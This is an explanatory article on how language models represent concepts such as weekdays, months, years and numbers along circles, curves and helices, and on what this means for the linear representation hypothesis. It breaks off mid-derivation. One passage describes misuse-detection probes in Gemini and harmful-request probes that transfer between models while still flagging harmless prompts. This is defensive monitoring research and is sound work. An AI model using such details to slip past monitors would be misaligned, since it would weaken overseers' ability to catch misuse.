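# Concepts that neural networks represent across several dimensions, and what they mean for the linear representation hypothesis

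## Directions, subspaces and the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is roughly the idea that each concept a neural network has learned corresponds to a direction in the space of its internal states. Much of the work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, assumes this. Since 2024, however, researchers have described several concepts that do not fit the hypothesis in its simplest form. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral, and some small networks store a sequence of symbols by size instead of by direction. To judge what these cases prove, we need a few technical concepts and a careful statement of the hypothesis, which combines two separate claims.

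### Activations and features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The activation space of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has 2,048 dimensions, but the arithmetic below needs only two.

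A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that gives every text a number, with "cat" and "happy" as examples. As a made-up illustration, if a network assigns "cat" the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8), then a text that is strongly about cats (strength 2) and mildly happy (strength 1) has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). In general, the activation for a text x is f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and z(x) lists the strength of every feature in x. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also requires that no strength is negative and that at most K strengths are nonzero for any one text. A sum that uses only a few of the available directions is called sparse.

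### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with weights that a researcher fits on labelled data. In the example, the weights (1, −0.75) recover the "cat" value, 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2, and the weights (0, 1.25) recover the "happy" value, 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The cat probe does not point the same way as the cat direction because it also has to give zero on the happy direction, (0.6, 0.8). Garg and colleagues use their cat and happy pair to make the point that the direction that writes a feature into the activation can differ from the direction that reads it out.

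A linear probe may fail only because it was trained to detect the wrong feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linear representation. Probes for "my piece or the opponent's piece" reached 99%. The network predicted moves for both colours, and its activations represented each piece relative to the player whose turn it was.

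Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on one line, so the first component, along (1, 2), captures all the variation and the second captures none. Researchers use PCA to reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three that they can plot. The plot can be misleading because a model may depend on directions with little variation. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), warned that when a shape looks clean in the early components, the part that looks like noise may be essential to its geometry.

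Finding a representation with either method doesn't establish that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which probes can detect, from its use, which researchers must test by intervening. They change an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, subtracting 2 × (1, 0), the cat component, from (2.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0.8), the happiness component, so the model should continue in a happy tone without mentioning the cat. Activation patching copies the new value from a run on a different text. Steering pushes the output towards a chosen concept, for example by adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to make the text happier. Formation and use can differ. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models place numbers along a curve but compare two numbers using a single straight direction.

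### More features than dimensions

Language has far more properties worth tracking than any activation space has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which causes some interference among the features.

Five features can be represented in a plane by directions 72 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, along each neighbour 0.31, and along the two far directions −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first feature's signal, at 0.69. If the third feature is also active at strength 1, the first and third readings fall to 0.19 each. The same subtraction then removes both and leaves a signal of 0.31 for the second feature, which is inactive. The scheme therefore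 works only if features are rarely active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this problem. When the five features were often active, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As activity became rarer, the networks represented more features.

High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than low-dimensional ones. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shape of Beliefs* that the cosine similarity of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Garg and colleagues show that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, linear probes can read every feature from a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m, so the number of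 features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the probes may be non-linear, only about k log(m/k) dimensions are needed, so requiring linear probes increases the number of dimensions by roughly a factor of *k*.

A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to undo superposition. It learns from many unlabelled activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write its training objective as the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on the number of dictionary elements in use. Ideally, the dictionary would include the cat direction (1, 0) and the happiness direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2.6, 0.8) would be rebuilt with strengths 2 and 1. The elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rebuild that activation just as well, but they would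 incur a larger penalty on happy texts with no cat in them, which need both of those elements and only one from the better dictionary. By mid-2024 Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, and Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many remained to be found. Each dictionary element is a single direction, so the method builds in the assumption that features are one-dimensional.

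### Two claims under one name

The idea behind the linear representation hypothesis predates the name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting the word vectors learned by a language network could complete analogies. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", as though one fixed step turned male words into female ones. This pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues cite a later set of word vectors, GloVe, that solved 75% of one collection of such analogies and fewer than 30% of a larger one.

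Elhage and colleagues gave the linear representation hypothesis its present form in 2022. They called a representation linear if features correspond to directions and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In 2023 Park and colleagues worked out three senses of linear representation: pairs of words that differ in one concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They showed that a suitable choice of inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles) unites the three, although their theory covers only a model's last layer. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

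The trouble with the 2022 definition came out in 2024, when Engels and colleagues reported weekdays on a circle. Two claims had been travelling together:

- **Additivity.** An activation is a sparse sum of features, and a feature grows stronger by scaling up.
- **One-dimensionality.** Each feature is a single direction, so one number says everything about its value.

Engels and colleagues challenged the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not the claim that they combine by addition (additivity). Olah replied for Anthropic that the 2022 definition had conflated the two claims and that additivity was the more fundamental. He wrote that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but that a failure of additivity would reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights. Researchers still disagree about which claim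 the name "linear representation hypothesis" should refer to, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses it for a whole family of hypotheses.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak version covers only some. The terms come from Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Counterexamples can refute only the strong version, and a single solid one is enough.

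### Seven weekdays on a circle

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, a day that comes α days after Monday has the coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7). Engels and colleagues use this formula to look for such circles in language models.

| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
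| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, so a probe that uses only this coordinate cannot distinguish them. The vertical coordinate distinguishes them, since it is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday.

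Tilting the single direction by about 13 degrees gives all seven days different values, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. One number can then identify the day, but because the values are out of calendar order, there is no simple way to calculate with them. No fixed step along the tilted line takes every day to the next. In the plane, a rotation by 51 degrees does this for every day. Applied to Tuesday, it gives (0.62 × 0.62 − 0.78 × 0.78, 0.78 × 0.62 + 0.62 × 0.78), which is (−0.22, 0.97), or Wednesday.

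The circular representation of weekdays contradicts the claim that each concept has a single direction, but it is compatible with additivity. A network can add a point in the weekday plane to the directions for "cat" and "happy", just as it can add a vector along a single direction.

The weekday circle is also a good place to separate three situations that discussions of "non-linear features" often mix up.

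Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if, loosely speaking, it cannot be split into independent features. Latitude and longitude take two coordinates, but they give these as an example of a pair that could be two independent features. The weekday coordinates depend on each other, because a horizontal value of 0.62 leaves only two possible vertical values.

A network can represent a concept along a curve inside a flat subspace. For example, it might store a temperature *t* at the point (t, t²). The points form a curve in a plane, but they encode only one quantity, which a probe on the first coordinate recovers exactly. The curve makes steering harder, because a straight line between two points on it leaves the curve. Halfway from −2 degrees, at (−2, 4), to 2 degrees, at (2, 4), is (0, 4), but zero degrees is stored at (0, 0). The weekday circle is curved as well as two-dimensional,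 and the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, (0.05, 0.22), lies close to the centre, where there is no day. The plane containing the curve is flat and fixed, so a researcher who has found it can remove, read or overwrite it with ordinary linear tools.

**Symbols that no fixed subspace can isolate.** Suppose a network must remember two symbols, each either A (+1) or B (−1), and stores them in one number as 10 times the first plus the second. The pairs AA, AB, BA and BB become 11, 9, −9 and −11. The sign gives the first symbol. The second is A at 11 and −9, and B at 9 and −11, so no single cut-off finds it. Finding it requires working out the first symbol and subtracting its share. The stored number is still a sum, but a linear method can't separate its terms because they lie on the same line, and overwriting that line changes both symbols. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and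 Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of this type in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a single state forward.

### Why single directions matter in practice

Methods that monitor or steer language models usually look for one direction per concept. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test several designs for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest multiplies each token's activation by one fixed set of weights and averages the results, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The designs that coped better with long prompts first pass the activations through a small neural network, so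 they no longer rely on one direction. For steering, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) ties a behavioural trait to one direction at one layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests stayed about as accurate on two successors of the model they were fitted on, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, however, they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line can also push a model's outputs away from its normal ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the weekday activations of Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another, either in a straight line or along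 the curve through the days. On their measure of how far the outputs strayed from normal, the straight route scored 0.93 and the curved route 0.34, and on the straight route the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

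## Weekdays and months as circles

Engels and colleagues at MIT found the weekday circle while developing a general method to identify features in a language model that need more than one dimension, without starting from a list of candidates. They first had to define a multidimensional feature, because any two unrelated features can be paired and called two-dimensional. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

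### When a feature needs two dimensions

Under their definition, a feature assigns a list of numbers to each input it applies to and is inactive on all others. The strengths of "cat" and "happy" together would count as a two-dimensional feature. To exclude such pairs, they call a feature reducible if its space can be rotated and shifted so that the coordinates split into two sets, a and b, that are either separable or a mixture.

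Separable means that a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b. Any normally distributed cloud of points is separable, however stretched or tilted, because rotating it to line its axes up with the coordinate axes makes the coordinates independent. In a mixture, the inputs fall into two non-overlapping groups, and in one of them b is always zero while a varies. The paper's example is "breed of dog", with one coordinate per breed that equals 1 for texts about that breed and 0 otherwise. The poodle and beagle coordinates are never active together, so "breed of dog" is a set of separate yes-or-no features.

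Suppose a model placed spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and that all four were equally common. These coordinates are dependent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. But if the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, the seasons sit at the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71), with each combination of signs occurring once. The first coordinate now separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, the second separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the two are independent. A perfect circle of four seasons is therefore reducible, whereas no rotation makes the coordinates independent for seven days evenly spaced on a circle.

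Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the group softened them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, S(f) = min I(a; b), where mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. The index is zero for the four seasons, and a high index suggests an irreducible feature. For seven equally common days at exact positions on the circle, the best rotation is the one in the earlier table of coordinates, where the vertical coordinate identifies the day and the horizontal one identifies Monday but narrows any other day only to two candidates. The mutual information there is 1.95 bits, and it rises to log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits at any angle where no two days share a coordinate.

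The ε-mixture index measures how often a feature is close to zero in some direction while it is active:

M_ε(f) = max over v, c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c define a line in the plane. The square root is the typical distance of the points from that line, and ε, which the group set to 0.1, determines the width of a thin band around it. The index is the largest share of points that any such band contains.

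For weekdays, the index is 0.86 for a seven-way one-hot code and 0.29 for a heptagon. In the one-hot code, each day has its own coordinate, which is 1 on that day and 0 on the others. If v picks out the Monday coordinate and c = 0, every day except Monday gives zero, so the band contains 6 of the 7 points. On the heptagon, a straight line can pass through at most two days. At ε = 0.1, the band around that line is at most about 0.2 radii wide, and three neighbouring days need 0.38, so the band also contains at most two days and the index is 2/7. The one-hot code is seven separate features, as the one-dimensional hypothesis predicts, whereas the heptagon is one feature with seven values.

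To estimate the indices from noisy data, the group tried 1,000 rotation angles for the first and used gradient descent to search for the best band for the second. They concede that the scores give only a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective, and that the definition is purely statistical, so it does not show whether the model uses the two coordinates together. They considered a definition based on interventions, under which a representation is reducible if the model's result on a task stays the same when it processes the representation's parts separately. They decided against it because a researcher would have to choose the task in advance, which rules out an open-ended search.

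With irreducible features in place of single directions, they restated the superposition hypothesis. An activation is a sum

x(t) = Σ V_i f_i(t)

where f_i(t) is the list of numbers that feature i gives to the text t, and V_i is a matrix that places this list in the activation space. For the weekday feature, V has two columns, and Tuesday contributes 0.62 times the first column plus 0.78 times the second. The subspaces, like the directions in the original hypothesis, are nearly orthogonal: no unit vector in one has a dot product above a small δ with a unit vector in another. This is stricter than the one-dimensional version, which would let the two weekday coordinates count as separate features however closely they depend on each other.

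Features with several dimensions take up more space, but the group proved that a network can still hold exponentially many. Their lower bound on the number grows as e to the power Cdδ²/k², where d is the number of dimensions of the activation space, k that of the largest feature, δ the overlap allowed between features and C a constant. Going from one-dimensional to two-dimensional features therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter. Their upper bound is exponentially higher, so the true capacity is uncertain. If it is near the lower bound, training strongly favors fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

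### Searching a dictionary for planes

No single dictionary element can represent a plane, so Engels and colleagues argued that a plane would show up as a group of many elements. Two elements can span the plane, but most points on the circle would then need both at once, and the training penalty grows with each active element. The penalty is lower when many elements are spread around the circle and each point uses only the few nearest to it. Neighbouring elements in the group have a high cosine similarity, while elements for unrelated features are nearly perpendicular.

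A small test supported the argument. When the group trained a sparse autoencoder with ten elements on points from one circle, the elements spread out around it. They then trained one with 64 elements on data from two circles in perpendicular planes. Sorting the elements into two clusters by similarity separated the planes and recovered both circles almost exactly.

For a language model, the researchers first cluster the autoencoder's dictionary elements by cosine similarity. They then run the autoencoder on a large amount of text with every element outside one cluster set to zero, skipping tokens on which nothing in the cluster is active. This rebuilds the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. They apply PCA to these rebuilt activations and either look at the plot or score it with the two indices.

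Engels et al. sorted roughly 25,000 sparse autoencoder elements from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and examined about half of the clusters by eye. In three clusters, the points ran in order around a loop, one for days of the week, one for months of the year and one for years of the twentieth century. The loops were clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component followed the intensity of the feature, which also set the loop's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

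The scores gave some independent support to the clusters found by eye. The group multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index, averaging each over several planes per cluster. By this measure the weekdays ranked 9th of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the two indices ranked the weekdays 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th, so a cluster's rank depends a good deal on the formula.

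The second model was Mistral 7B, with 65,536 dictionary elements at layer 8. The researchers linked each element to its two nearest neighbours, cut links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and again found circles of days and months. These circles also included "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

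No other feature found in Mistral was both easy to interpret and clearly irreducible. The paper lists this scarcity among its limitations and gives several possible reasons: the researchers may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering method may be too weak, or there may be few to find. If there are few, the one-dimensional picture would be right apart from a handful of exceptions.

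Measurements of the same kind of clusters in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) suggest that their elements are moderately crowded into shared dimensions. The paper divides the number of elements in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio is 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B, compared with about 1.3 if the elements were perpendicular.

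### Calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them calendar arithmetic, a task on which such circles would be useful. The prompts read "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". Seven starting days and seven intervals give 49 weekday problems, and twelve starting months and twelve intervals give 144 month problems.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
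|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random choice | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance at weekday and month arithmetic, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. The larger models' weekday errors are far from random. Mistral missed all seven problems with an interval of seven days, where the answer is the starting day. Llama answered "Tuesday" to five of the seven problems that start from Friday, and got only one of the seven right. Neither model could do the same arithmetic in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

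Scores on such tasks depend heavily on the wording. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the newer Llama 3.1 8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" and measured 82% accuracy on months and 92% on weekdays. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a phrasing closer to the original and reports 95% on months for the same model, 85% for Mistral 0.3 7B and 70% for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses prompts built from three months and reports that the model's first choice was correct 62% of the time.

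### Moving a point around the circle

The main intervention changed the starting day inside the model. Engels and colleagues took the activations on the day token and reduced them to their top five principal components to avoid overfitting. They then fitted a linear probe, which they called a circular probe, to predict the day's two coordinates on a circle from those components. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced the activation with the average over all prompts, then moved its position in the probe's plane to Thursday's point, (−0.90, 0.43). They did not copy in an activation from a Thursday prompt. Averaging out everything else removed any second copy of "Monday" that later layers could have used.

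The effect was measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate next token before the scores become probabilities, so a negative difference means that the model scores the new answer higher. Across 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions, moving the point in the early layers worked almost as well as copying in the entire activation from a run with the other day or month. It usually worked better than copying only the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt and no longer depends on the original position.

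The group then moved the point to positions where no real weekday lies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2, and recorded which day the model ranked highest as the answer at each position. The pattern indicated that the angle encodes the starting day. A one-hot code or a single line would not produce this pattern, so the sweep is better evidence for a two-dimensional representation than the plots are.

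To connect this circle to the one that the search had found without labels, the group projected Mistral's layer 8 activations onto the plane from the sparse autoencoder's weekday cluster and fitted the probe inside it. Interventions at layer 8 were slightly weaker with this probe than with the ordinary circular probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58. When the group applied both probes to layer 6 without refitting, the ordinary probe had almost no effect (0.029), while the sparse autoencoder probe still reached −2.32. The sparse autoencoder's plane may have transferred better because a probe fitted to 49 prompts can easily pick up accidental features of one layer.

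### The circle as input to a sum

These interventions establish that the model takes the starting day from the circle, but not how it gets from there to the answer. On the last token, where the answer forms, the group saw no circle in the top principal components. After they used regression to remove everything that the starting day and the interval could explain separately, the remainder in Mistral's layer 25 formed a clean circle of answer days. This suggested to them that the model may add by combining angles, as in the "clock" method known from small networks.

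Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B finds the answer by rotating a point around the weekday circle, and the idea failed. They repeated the circular probes and found the circle on the starting day's token across the layers. At the last token, the model combines the day with the interval at layer 18, but they could not reliably recover a circle of answers there until layers 22 to 25. If the model used rotation, the circle should have been present at layer 18.

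They next trained a procedure to find a small subspace, of 8 or 16 dimensions, in which copying an activation from one run to another changes the model's answer as predicted. When they copied the subspace's contents from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

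Copying activations in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made the model produce 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, gave different numbers. The model evidently turns August into 8, adds 6 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, and converts 14 to February some layers later. Even when the model answered a question wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the activations often contained the correct total, 30.

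This result narrows the claim by Engels and colleagues (2024) that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B the circle holds the input and, at the end, the output, but the calculation in between uses a different representation. Any arrangement that keeps the seven days apart would be enough to identify the input, so their calendar order needs another explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to ordinary text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The base-10 finding comes from a single model and only from questions that add forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how 14 becomes February.

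### A ring or seven separate points

The days of the week could lie on a circle without the model representing anything between them. In ordinary text, Engels and colleagues found the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing in between. To test whether positions between the days represent times between them, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the weekday plane. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before and the late version closer to the day after, as they would if the circle represented continuous time.

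The results of Wurgaft and colleagues seemed to support the same conclusion. The researchers steered along the curve and also drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities for weekday questions. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched the outputs less well, at 0.89 and 0.53.

In October 2026, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) challenged both readings by testing the gaps between weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The researchers fitted the same kind of closed curve as Wurgaft's group, moved the activation around it in equal steps, and watched the output. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, it changed smoothly, as Wurgaft's group had reported. However, layer 28 is so close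 to the output that a position there translates almost directly into scores for the next token, so the smooth change is weak evidence about whether earlier layers treat the day as continuous.

They also mapped how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, both on the curve and around it. The map had seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes. Earlier work had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect, which would mean that they rarely fall between the spokes. This inference is not certain, because the causes of the low-sensitivity regions are still unclear and part of the pattern came from the output scores of the weekday names. When the researchers blocked those names, the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

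Their evidence about time of day does not depend on that inference. They ran prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock hours and seven days, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, they reproduced the shift that Engels's group had seen, with early times nearer the day before and late times nearer the day after. The shift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

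The shift also had almost no effect on the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the "late minus early" direction, outside the plane, changed it by one to two hours. Llama represents the time of day in a different subspace from the day of the week.

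The gaps between days seem to represent neither times nor uncertainty between two days. The test prompts for uncertainty ranged from certainty to an even split, for example "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the uncertainty grew, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke, not towards the other day. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller. This fits the radius sweep in Mistral, where the angle represented the day, and it suggests that the radius represents how certain the day is.

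Natural text gave a similar result. The researchers took almost 50,000 short excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and found the points widely scattered in the plane. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six. This showed that the preceding words shift all seven days together without rotating the circle. Once the researchers removed this common shift, the points formed seven tight clusters.

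The test covered only tokens that name a weekday, so it does not explain the "weekend" elements that Engels's group found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. Weekdays are also a hard case for continuity because the concept has only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts such as colour behave differently. Their result does not make the circle reducible, because the definition does not involve continuity, and the heptagon scores 0.29 on the mixture index with nothing between its corners. The result does undermine the practice of drawing a smooth curve through a few averages and treating every point on it as meaningful.

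### Years, dates and durations

The circles can also bend out of a flat plane. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, viewed the same clusters in three dimensions. Mistral's days and months, which look like rings in two dimensions, rise and fall along the third principal component. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a similar pattern for months. This bending can be useful because a linear probe can read more functions of the month from a loop that winds through many dimensions than from a flat one.

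When a third dimension is included, the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 lie on a single winding curve, like a timeline, so the "circle" of years that ranked 15th in the original search is better described as a bent line. The order of the years along the curve matches the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years are further apart, and the distances fit well (a correlation of 0.99) if each year's position is log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Full calendar dates, however, do form a loop in a text embedding model from OpenAI, and distances around the loop correlate at 0.97 with the number of days between dates.

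A curve that represents years can also affect what a model writes. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve to Llama 2 7B's representations of the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. By moving activations along the curve, Modell could make the model complete a prompt about a release date with a chosen year.

All these studies began with a plausible shape and checked that it fitted. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built a method for making shapes compete. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling takes a set of activations with known labels, here times, and a formula for how far apart any two labels should be if the hypothesised shape is right. If y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and δ is the gap between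 two dates, the formula for a circle is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

The formula for a circle puts the first and last days of the year at distance 0 and dates half a year apart at distance 2. The formula for a line is δ, which puts the first and last days as far apart as possible. The method then searches for a linear projection W, here into three dimensions, that brings the distances between projected activations as close as possible to the target distances. The score, called stress, is the remaining squared error on activations not used in the fit, divided by the sum of the squared target distances. The method selects the shape with the lowest stress.

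The group compared seven formulas, for lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, some with logarithmic spacing. The prompts described three people and asked questions such as who had taken a bus first. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters. A circle fitted calendar dates best across the families. Durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, so the distance from days to weeks was about the same as the distance from months to years. The group warns that its own labels were also spaced logarithmically, which may have produced this effect.

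The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring instead of who was born first, the same dates formed separate clusters by the last token. A concept's geometry thus depends partly on the task and on which token a researcher examines. A weekday circle on the token "Monday" does not guarantee one on the token that produces the answer.

To test whether the subspaces mattered, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to them in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, on the three tasks where the models did best. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while the same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect until that subspace reached about 100 dimensions. The subspace therefore carries information the model needs. But noise would also have lowered accuracy if the same information about dates lay along a straight line, so this result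 is weaker evidence for a circle than the interventions in Mistral.

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling can only rank the shapes that a researcher proposes, and different shapes often get very similar scores. The group needed 500 rounds of resampling to find a clear best shape for each task. They suggest that there may sometimes be no single correct shape, because a model may represent the same concept with several geometries and use whichever suits the task.

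## Numbers as a helix

A circle suits weekdays and months because they repeat. Language models also place whole numbers on circles, several at once, even though whole numbers do not repeat. They combine these circles with a straight line that follows the numbers' size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Researchers first found number circles in small networks trained only on modular addition, which divides a sum by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. On a clock face, 8 + 6 = 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2.

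### Adding angles

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), by Ziming Liu and colleagues, studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Its toy model learns a vector, or embedding, for each number and computes the answer from the sum of two embeddings. The model can answer new problems if pairs of numbers with the same total have embeddings with the same midpoint. This is true of evenly spaced points on a line, where the midpoint of 2 and 5 is also the midpoint of 3 and 4. Small transformers trained on modular addition generalised once their embeddings formed a circle.

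Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, alternate between two operations. Attention copies information from one token to another through several parallel units called heads. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token on its own.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The network places the number a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/113, where the whole number k sets how many turns the numbers make in all. It therefore has the coordinates cos θ_a and sin θ_a for one number, and cos θ_b and sin θ_b for the other. The formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum turn these into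 the coordinates of the answer:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

If a + b is 113 or more, the angle has passed some extra full turns, which do not change the point, so the network never has to subtract 113. To score a candidate answer c, it uses the same kind of formula once more:

cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c) = cos(θ_a + θ_b) cos θ_c + sin(θ_a + θ_b) sin θ_c

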